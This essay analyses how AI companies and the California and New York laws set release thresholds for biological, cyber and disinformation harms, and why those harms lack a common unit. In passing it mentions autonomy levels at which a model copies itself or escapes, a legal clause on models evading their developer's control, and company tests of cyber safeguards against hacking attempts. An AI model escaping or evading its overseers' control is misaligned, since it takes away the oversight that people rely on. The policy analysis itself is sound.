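# Comparing biological, cyber and disinformation harms when setting AI release thresholds

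## What a release threshold is and why the three harms lack a common unit

A release threshold is a limit that a developer or lawmaker sets in advance for artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model that exceeds the limit cannot be released, or can be released only under stated safeguards. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks.

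Release thresholds can cover biological attacks, cyberattacks and disinformation, among other harms. Analysts usually measure the harm from biological attacks in deaths and from cyberattacks in money, and they have no agreed measure for disinformation. A company with a threshold for each therefore has no obvious way to tell whether the thresholds are equally strict, or to add the harms up.

The form of access, or release condition, also matters. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it to vetted customers, open it to the public through an interface, or publish its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety features, so a model that is acceptable under one release condition can be unacceptable under another.

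### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate two kinds of threshold that can decide a release. A capability threshold states what the model can do, for instance give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. Their example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. (Regulators also use thresholds of training computation, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act, but the authors regard these as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.)

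Other industries have long used risk thresholds. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight to a probability of 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

AI companies have mostly written capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, and two cyber policies show the difference. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets its threshold at help with cyberattacks that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing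 AI Safety Thresholds* that a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. But Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify a probability or an amount of harm, so it only outlines a risk threshold.

Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many people want to do damage, what resources they have and how well society defends itself. Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for focusing mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that harm is, which can make capability thresholds too strict. They prefer risk thresholds in principle but do not trust the estimates, because there are few past incidents, the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood, and knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. A company that must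 keep its estimated risk below a threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

Two years later, the estimates were still weak. Anterola and colleagues worked out expected harm for cyberattacks in detail, but they describe their parameter values as illustrative priors they chose themselves.

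Terminology varies. OpenAI's 2023 policy defined its "risk thresholds" by what a model can do, which makes them capability thresholds in the sense used here.

### The three harms side by side

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual unit | Deaths or casualties | Dollars | None agreed |
| Frequency | Sophisticated attacks: effectively none in the modern era | Constant; 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024 | Constant, but with no agreed way to count incidents |
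| Worst case | Mass death, possibly far beyond COVID-19 | Attack on critical infrastructure, which can also kill | Undefined without a unit |
| Record | A few very dissimilar cases | Large, with wide gaps | No agreed series of harm done |
| Link to a model | Experts judge how much a model would help at each stage | Tests on simulated networks, then assumptions about real attackers | Runs through the beliefs and choices of many people |

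Biology and cyber differ more in their record of past attacks than in their units. Even for cyber, the numbers are rough. Anterola and colleagues adopt a global estimate of $500 billion in losses a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. But analysts can use breach reports and vulnerability databases to find and correct a mistaken attack rate. Anterola and colleagues write that no such correction is possible for biology, because nobody can test a model against attacks that have never happened. An estimate of expected deaths from biological misuse can therefore deserve much less trust than an estimate of expected cyber losses, even when the two are presented in the same way.

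The units are partly a convention. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure can kill people, and a biological attack would also cost money and disrupt society. Koessler and colleagues treat the type of harm (deaths, injuries, economic damage) and its domain as separate questions, so a threshold might cover all deaths or only deaths from biological attacks.

The period over which harm is counted also matters. They suggest that twelve months would fit the yearly business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, which would put the harm outside that window. A one-year limit suits cyber losses well, since they occur daily, but could miss much of the biological risk.

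### Expected harm, marginal risk and the value of a statistical life

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over a stated period. Anterola and colleagues write it, for each route of attack, as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by one success, in whatever unit suits the domain. With invented numbers: 10,000 attempts a year, of which 20 percent succeed at a cost of $50,000 each, give an expected harm of $100 million a year. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people gives ten expected deaths a year, although in almost every year the actual number would be zero.

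Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what would happen without it. If the model raises the success rate in the cyber example from 20 to 25 percent, it adds 500 successful attacks, and the marginal risk is $25 million a year.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 1 percent rise in annual losses of $500 billion adds $5 billion a year, whereas doubling a one-in-a-million chance of an attack adds only another one in a million. Yet biological evidence tends to come as ratios. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write laboratory protocols, for example, scores were 1.82 times as high with one model and 1.97 times as high with a later one. Anterola and colleagues also sketch a biological threshold as a ratio,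 such as a doubling of the probability of success. Evaluators can estimate a ratio without knowing the base rate, which nobody knows in biology. But without the base rate, they can't convert the ratio into a number of deaths to compare with a cyber loss.

The baseline is harder to settle. "What would happen without the model" could mean a world without any AI systems, the world with today's systems, or the world with competitors' systems but without the company's own earlier ones. Companies have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 framework measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI.

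Suppose a new model would add $25 million a year in cyber losses to a world without AI, but only $2 million to a world where a rival's similar model is already public. A $10 million limit would forbid the release if the baseline is the world without AI, but permit it if the baseline includes the rival's model. If each new model is compared only with the previous one, twenty releases that each add $2 million can add $40 million in total without any of them crossing the limit. But if the baseline is fixed in the past, a company may have to withhold a model even though anyone can already get the same help elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues don't settle which baseline to use, but they warn against counting systems that competitors are expected to release, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

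The value of a statistical life is the dollar amount a government uses to value each death avoided, based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, the ten expected deaths in the biological example come to $142 million a year, so deaths and cyber losses can both be measured in dollars.

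Whether to convert deaths into money is disputed. Anterola and colleagues mention that the conversion is available but keep biological harm in casualties to avoid adding a "contestable conversion parameter". One reason for doubt is that the monetary value of a death is derived from small risks spread over many people, and it is far from clear that the same value holds when 100,000 people die in a single event. The conversion also can't measure harm from disinformation, except where disinformation leads to deaths that someone can count.

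### Lacking a common unit and being impossible to compare

Many philosophers think that the lack of an accepted exchange rate does not show that the harms cannot be compared. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable when they cannot both be measured on a cardinal scale, which is a scale with units, like a yardstick. Human life and money are a standard candidate. Some philosophers hold that life has a special status that no price can express. If so, cost-benefit analysis cannot accurately weigh lives saved against the cost of safety equipment.

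In Chang's usage, two things are incomparable only if no positive relation, such as "better", "worse" or "equally good", holds between them. This is a much stronger claim than saying that they lack a shared unit. Things without a shared unit may still be ranked, or one may exceed the other by an amount that people can state only roughly. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang uses the example of justice and mercy. No unit measures both, but a state policy of proportional punishment is better for the state's political legitimacy than a meter maid's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

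The same holds for the harms from AI. An engineered epidemic that kills a million people is worse than a fraud that costs a bank $10,000, and we can see this without putting a price on each life. Chang adds that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. The epidemic is far worse for public safety than a campaign of false claims about polling places, but the order might be reversed if the covering consideration were the fairness of one particular election. A threshold that covers several domains must therefore specify the respect in which their harms are to be equally bad, and a phrase like "severe harm" does not specify one.

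Harms are hardest to compare when neither is clearly worse. Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" more strictly than Chang, for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents his argument through a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. So they are not equal. The same test applies to an attack that kills 60 people and an outage that costs $3 billion. If the two were equally bad, the outage would obviously be worse once it cost $3.01 billion. But someone who could not say which was worse before will probably not find the answer obvious after that increase.

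Philosophers have replied to Raz in several ways. The options may have a definite order that we don't know enough to see, or the word "better" may be vague, with borderline cases like those of "bald". Chang holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, and that a rational choice between them is still possible. If the problem is ignorance, whoever sets a threshold needs more research. If it is vagueness or parity, no amount of data will produce the missing exchange rate, and someone with the authority has to pick a line within a range of defensible ones.

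Ranking harms by severity has a serious limit, because expected harm is size multiplied by probability, and a rank can't be multiplied. Someone who knows that an epidemic is worse than an outage still doesn't know whether a 1 percent chance of the epidemic is worse than a 10 percent chance of the outage. Chang concludes more generally that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis, which survive at best as crude heuristics.

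### Equal strictness and a single verdict

How much this limit matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. One purpose is to make thresholds equally strict across domains, so that a model just below the cyber threshold is about as dangerous as one just below the biological threshold. Another is to combine all domains into one verdict on a model. The two are often confused. Koessler and colleagues describe American rules on rocket launches that illustrate the difference. The rules used to set separate limits, each of 30 in a million, for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. These limits were equally strict, and the risks were not added together. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three risks combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits, 90 in a million.

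The overall level hardly changed, but some decisions would change. For example, a launch might have a risk of 40 in a million from debris and 10 in a million each from toxic release and blast. It would fail under separate limits, because 40 exceeds 30. It would pass under the combined limit with a total of 60, because the low risks from toxic release and blast offset the high risk from debris.

The three risks could be added in this way because they were all on one scale. To make thresholds equally strict, someone has to judge that the harms at those thresholds are about equally bad, and a rough judgement may be enough. Adding scores to reach a single verdict is more demanding because it needs an exchange rate that holds over the whole range of possible scores. The worst category can decide the verdict instead, as in OpenAI's first scorecard, but the levels must then mean much the same in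 every category.

Setting equally strict limits for each domain also lets the total permitted risk grow with the number of domains. Ten domains with a limit of 30 in a million each would allow 300 in a million. Koessler and her co-authors therefore hold that, other things equal, a threshold that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter.

The authors argue that if thresholds for cyber and biological risk use the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, a company can set them at the same level, which leads, "if done well", to a consistent allocation of safety resources. Capability thresholds set without risk estimates may unintentionally sit at very different levels of risk, leading the company to spend heavily on a small danger while neglecting a larger one. The authors concede that a company could get the same benefit by estimating the risks and spending accordingly, without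 setting a threshold.

The concession weakens the argument considerably, because it leaves a case for measuring in common units but not for limits. Sensible spending also requires knowing how much it costs to reduce each harm. If averting one expected death costs $1 million in biosecurity and $50 million in cyber defence, equal limits can still misdirect money. Regulators who use the same unit can also differ in how strict they are. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

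Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies may want to begin with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths. In the same footnote, they add that disinformation and societal disruption should not be neglected for that reason, but that someone must first develop suitable metrics for them. Until then, a company that allocates its safety budget by expected harm has no figure for disinformation and can easily end up counting it as zero.

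## OpenAI's scorecard and the rule that the worst category decides

OpenAI's first release rule, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), put persuasion on the same scale as hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks, acquire resources and eventually copy itself. OpenAI could release a model only if all its ratings were medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if they were all high or below.

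The framework covered catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. It gave no number for "many". Persuasion fits this definition only loosely, since a propaganda campaign can change the result of an election without killing anyone or causing traceable economic damage.

### The four levels

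OpenAI planned to rate each model twice. Evaluators would first test it without safeguards, using versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, to find out the worst it could do. They would then repeat the tests with safeguards such as training the model to refuse requests, removing dangerous material from its training data and limiting access to trusted customers. The first rating determined how well the company had to protect the model's weights from theft, and the second determined whether it could release the model.

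The table paraphrases the upper three levels. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a software flaw the developer does not yet know about.

| | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for instance by more than halving the time | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Develops zero-day exploits for all software projects, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
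| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or people with basic training create a threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone create a known one, or runs the whole production process through connected equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a person who can bring about change across a whole country | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
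| Autonomy | Chains actions together and acquires resources | Does open-ended research tasks that bring self-improvement closer | Survives and copies itself, escapes, or does AI research with no human help |

OpenAI justified each level within its own category. It judged that medium CBRN help posed limited risk because the people who benefit are already experts. It set the persuasion levels by the kind of human work a model could replace at almost no cost. But it didn't compare the same level across categories, and it called all its levels speculative.

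### How persuasion set GPT-4o's rating

In the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. Under OpenAI's framework, the overall rating equals the highest rating in any category, so persuasion alone raised the model's overall rating from low to medium.

The evidence for that rating was thin. OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions and compared the results with those for articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writing in three of twelve comparisons. This put the text version marginally into medium under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance.

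OpenAI rated the voice version as low risk. In a study of more than 3,800 people, the model's audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of talking to a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen to 0.8 percent, and that of the clips was slightly negative.

The results in the other categories were well below the medium level. OpenAI gave the model 172 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level. It also failed in all 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running without help. For biology, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat, some using only the internet and others using GPT-4o or a version trained not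 to refuse. OpenAI concluded that the model did not help enough to reach the medium level.

So the only one of the four categories with no agreed measure of harm set the overall rating. This didn't affect the release, since OpenAI could release models rated medium. A high rating for persuasion would have stopped it, as would a high rating for CBRN. OpenAI described a hypothetical case of this kind in its 2023 framework, saying it would hold back a model rated high for persuasion until safeguards lowered the rating to medium, and would protect the weights from foreign disinformation groups.

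### What the highest-category rule assumes

The rule treats the same rating as equally serious in every category. One model could be rated high because it can sway politics across a country, and another because it can help someone with an introductory biology course create a biological weapon. OpenAI would have held back both. That may well be right, but it implies that both dangers are intolerable, and OpenAI gave no argument for placing them at the same level.

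The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework but objected that the thresholds for "critical" risk, and the threshold for "high" risk in autonomy, seemed too high. If this is correct, OpenAI's standard for "high" risk was more lenient for autonomy than for the other categories.

Under this rule, ratings below the worst one also have no effect on the decision. Suppose analysts could express all four kinds of harm in dollars, and a high rating began at $100 million of expected harm a year in each category. OpenAI could release a model expected to cause $90 million of harm in every category, $360 million in total, but not one expected to cause $110 million through cyberattacks and almost nothing elsewhere. A compensatory rule, which adds up the harm across categories, would treat the first model as the more harmful one.

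Moderate abilities can also make one another more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were likely to interact, and noted that autonomy allows misuse on a large scale. A model rated medium for hacking, persuasion and autonomy would still be rated medium overall, even though it might, with little human help, find targets, write convincing messages to their staff and exploit the access it gains.

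OpenAI's main reason for acting on any single category was that a model's abilities do not all grow at the same pace. If the scores were averaged, low scores in three categories could hide a dangerous ability in the fourth. This argument is strong when one ability is enough for a catastrophe, as with biological weapons. It is weaker for fraud or disinformation, where harm can build up from many moderate contributions.

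The overall rating added little to the release decision. A model's highest rating is medium or below exactly when all its ratings are, so OpenAI could have checked each category separately and reached the same decision. The overall rating mostly gave the public a one-word summary of the model, which didn't show whether a "medium" reflected a risk from op-eds or from weapons.

### Separate gates and GPT-6 Astra

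In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the overall rating. It kept two levels, High and Critical, and applied them separately to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in a category needs safeguards against that danger before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, preferring to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

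According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI replaced the scorecard with Capabilities Reports, which record whether a model has crossed a threshold. New Safeguards Reports cover how the company designs and checks its protections. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release.

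OpenAI now defines severe harm for all the gates as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If OpenAI regards these two limits as equally bad, the definition could imply a price per casualty. The definition makes the gates more comparable, since all of them concern outcomes of at least that size, but it sets no minimum probability for those outcomes. A model rated High for cyber might have a 1 percent chance of contributing to such a disaster and a model rated High for biology a 1 in 10,000 chance, and both ratings could still be correct.

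With a separate threshold for each category, a company can also change one without changing the others. In 2023, a model reached the Critical level for cyber if it could develop zero-day exploits across all software projects. The 2025 wording, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, requires such exploits only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can now reach Critical with less ability.

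In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It then released the model with its strongest cyber functions restricted. The restrictions applied only to cybersecurity, so people could still use the model for other work.

The 2023 rule might have led to much the same release. Astra would have been rated critical overall, and OpenAI would have needed safeguards that brought the rating down to medium. But the company already counted limiting a model to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so a restricted version could have qualified. OpenAI no longer has to give the protected model a new rating on a single scale used for every danger.

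### Anthropic's two biological levels and its missing cyber level

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its policy on if-then commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes these as commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has two such levels for chemical and biological weapons.

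A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. The upper level concerns new weapons whose effects could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, who Anthropic suggests may number in the hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this upper level in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

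At the lower level, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, exemptions for trusted users and controls against theft of the weights. At the upper level, it extends protections at least as strong to more uses. It also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but does not commit to them unconditionally, arguing that a company that stops alone might leave AI development to less careful rivals. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't automatically prevent a release.

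Cyber has no equivalent level. An earlier version of the policy described a model that could greatly improve or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Anterola and colleagues observe that the February 2026 version dropped the category without settling either. Version 3.4 did not restore it. The remaining thresholds concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons, but none for cyber.

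Even so, Anthropic heavily restricts its models' cyber functions. It writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) that its generally available models block most cyber work. For the six months before that announcement, it offered its Claude Mythos models to a group of organisations that secure the most critical software.

Mythos Preview, an early model in this line, had probably crossed Anthropic's formal threshold for the lower chemical and biological level, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's assessments. The model could not cross a cyber threshold, however capable it was, because Anthropic had none.

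OpenAI and Anthropic both gave selected users more access to a model's cyber abilities than they gave the general public. OpenAI had published the level of cyber ability at which it required safeguards, while Anthropic relied on its own judgement. Outsiders can therefore see that Anthropic restricted Mythos, but not how weak the model would have had to be for Anthropic to release it without restrictions. If Anthropic had released Mythos with no cyber restrictions, outsiders could not have shown that it was breaking its policy.

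### The case for separate gates

Separate gates are attractive mainly because nobody has to agree on how many dollars of cyber losses are as bad as one death. Biologists can decide what help with a weapon is unacceptable, and security specialists can do the same for hacking, each using their own tests. A company can then act on a dangerous result in one domain without waiting for a method that covers every domain.

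Separate gates also let a company fit its safeguards to the danger. Anthropic, for example, divides cyber access into three levels. Defense Access is for organisations that investigate attacks and find flaws in their own systems. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks with permission. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applicants for it together with the US government.

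Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under these conditions on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each challenge under each condition. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Depending on the release condition, the same model can therefore be nearly useless or quite effective for such attacks.

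These results come from the company's own tests on only ten challenges, and they don't show how well the safeguards would stop an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking pieces. But they support the claim that a company can restrict one kind of misuse without withholding the whole model. OpenAI had already argued in 2023 that domain-specific safeguards reduce the need for broader and more disruptive measures.

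The benefits of access also differ between domains. Partners in Anthropic's restricted programme found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. If defenders fix them, the model could do less harm. A single gate for all domains would make it harder to account for such benefits in the domains where they arise.

### Unequal strictness that nobody can see

A company that doesn't set an exchange rate between harms still compares them implicitly when it sets its thresholds. Suppose that each year a model just below the company's biological threshold adds 20 expected deaths, and one just below its cyber threshold adds $50 million in losses. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death avoided, the biological threshold allows $284 million of harm, more than five times as much as the cyber threshold. Nobody could notice this gap and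 object to it from the thresholds alone, because they specify capabilities rather than expected deaths or losses.

Leaving out a category is an extreme case of unequal strictness. OpenAI's framework now has no threshold for persuasion, and Anthropic's has none for hacking ability. Both companies may address these dangers by other means, as Anthropic clearly does for cyber. But leaving a category out of the formal thresholds gives it a weight of zero there, and that weight is also open to dispute.

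The triggers are also less clear than they look, because whether a model "significantly" helps someone make a weapon is a matter of judgement. Anthropic admits that it cannot say in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues warn that if outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can exploit them to justify a faster or wider release while claiming to meet much the same safety commitments as its rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that Anthropic's new public reports make its decisions more transparent but still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

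A company could partly fix this without combining the domains. It could publish a rough estimate of the harm it expects from a model just below each threshold, with a wide range where the evidence is poor. Outsiders could then at least ask why one range was so much higher than another. For biology, the range might be too wide to support any conclusion.

Anthropic has also published a broader list of harms, without thresholds. *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (2025) distinguishes physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, and harms to individual autonomy. For each, it considers factors such as likelihood, scale, duration and the people affected. Disinformation fits under societal harm and perhaps autonomy, and a cyberattack on a hospital can count as both economic and physical harm. But Anthropic doesn't assign weights to the five kinds of harm, so two people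 could fill in the list identically for the same model and still disagree about whether to release it.

Anthropic's scaling policy has the same difficulty. It requires an overall risk assessment every three to six months as well as one for each threat, and the company must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate, but the policy has no rule for weighing one kind of harm against another.

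## The legal test of 50 casualties or one billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and New York has since adopted almost the same definition.

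### The definition in SB 53

The policy database AGORA reproduces the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to harm above either limit. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

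- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but "foreseeable and material" does not specify a probability.

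The definition also treats biology and cyber differently. A model only has to help with a weapon to count, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang steals $3 billion with a model as its technical adviser but makes every decision itself. The theft is three times the $1 billion threshold, yet it seems to fall outside the definition unless the model also evaded someone's control. A July 2025 draft would have covered the theft because it included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

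The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A third exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". This partly settles which baseline to use when measuring marginal risk, because a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions but not to a rival's chatbot.

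"Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss. The text doesn't mention lost income, so if a cyberattack closes a port for a month, it is unclear how much of the cost would count towards the billion dollars.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, and the law does not forbid them from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. If they break their own framework, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The figures of 50 casualties and one billion dollars therefore affect a release only through the capability thresholds that each company derives from them.

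### How the limits developed

California's previous attempt, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have worked more directly by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Newsom vetoed it, agreeing that California should not wait for a catastrophe but wanting rules based on an analysis of how AI capabilities were actually developing.

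The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an early version of the bill that set a test of mass casualties for weapons and at least $500 million in damage for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Nobody had to compare casualties with dollars, but a cyberattack that killed hundreds of hospital patients and did little property damage would have failed the test for cyberattacks. It could have counted only under a catch-all clause for other threats to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

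Legislators closed this gap in the version they passed by counting a cyberattack if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. For weapons, they kept casualties as the only measure. They also kept a catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. This clause would have required developers, and eventually courts, to compare the severity of different kinds of harm, which the rest of the definition avoided. It would have been difficult to apply because the bill did not define "mass casualties".

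SB 53 applies both the casualty threshold and the money threshold to every cause on its list. A radiological attack that contaminates a business district can now count even if it injures hardly anyone. The drafters dropped the "comparable severity" clause and replaced "mass casualties" with a number. In July 2025 that number was more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from that month, *SB 53* (2025). The drafters changed it once, to more than 50 by September, and kept the money threshold at $1 billion.

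New York made the same change. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its limits at 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators then replaced these with California's limits. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also copies California's list of causes and its exclusions.

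The California and New York laws differ mainly in enforcement. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's. New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Its law takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### What "or" avoids and what it leaves out

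The word "or" lets lawmakers cover deaths and financial losses in one definition without putting a price on a life. An attack that kills 60 people exceeds one limit and the destruction of $3 billion in property exceeds the other, so the law treats both as catastrophic. Lawmakers have to agree that each limit alone marks a harm serious enough for the law to cover, but they don't have to decide which harm is worse.

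The rule can miss an incident that falls just below both limits. If C is the number of people killed or seriously injured and D the property damage, SB 53 covers an incident when

C > 50 or D > $1 billion

A rule that added the two harms together could instead cover it when

C / 50 + D / $1 billion > 1

An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million in property would score 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 under the additive rule, well above the threshold of 1. SB 53 would not classify it as catastrophic, although it would classify an attack that seriously injures 51 people and damages no property that way. Separate limits for debris and blast in rocket launches also failed to account for combined harm. But the additive rule requires an exchange rate between harms, and this one treats 50 casualties as equal to $1 billion of damage.

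Many small losses also fall outside the definition, because the harm must come from a single incident. A model that commits 10,000 unrelated thefts of $200,000 each, with no human supervision, steals $2 billion without reaching the limit. The July draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have included some of these thefts. The final wording suits biological attacks, where one release can kill thousands, better than it suits cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues point out that cybercrime estimates usually add up a year's losses.

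The definition does not rank harms above the limits. A chemical attack that injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills ten million both count as catastrophic. California's legislators wrote in their findings that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the definition doesn't help developers work out that proportion. Nor does it help a company with money to reduce only one of two catastrophic risks choose between them.

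The test doesn't count political harm, so disinformation that only changes the result of an election can't reach either limit. Spreading a false rumour is also not on the list of causes, even if it sets off riots in which 60 people die. Those deaths might still count if the model had escaped human control, or had acted alone in a way that amounted to one of the listed crimes. The list does include theft by false pretence, so the test covers a model that swindles investors out of $2 billion on its own in one incident.

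California's legislators knew about the danger of AI disinformation. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists propaganda and misinformation first among the malicious uses of AI, before cyberattacks and biological weapons, and warns that large-scale manipulation could undermine democratic institutions. However, the definition it then summarises excludes such manipulation.

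### Implied exchange rates

If the two limits in a definition mark equally bad harms, dividing the dollar limit by the casualty limit gives an implied exchange rate. For SB 53, the rate is $1 billion / 50 = $20 million per casualty.

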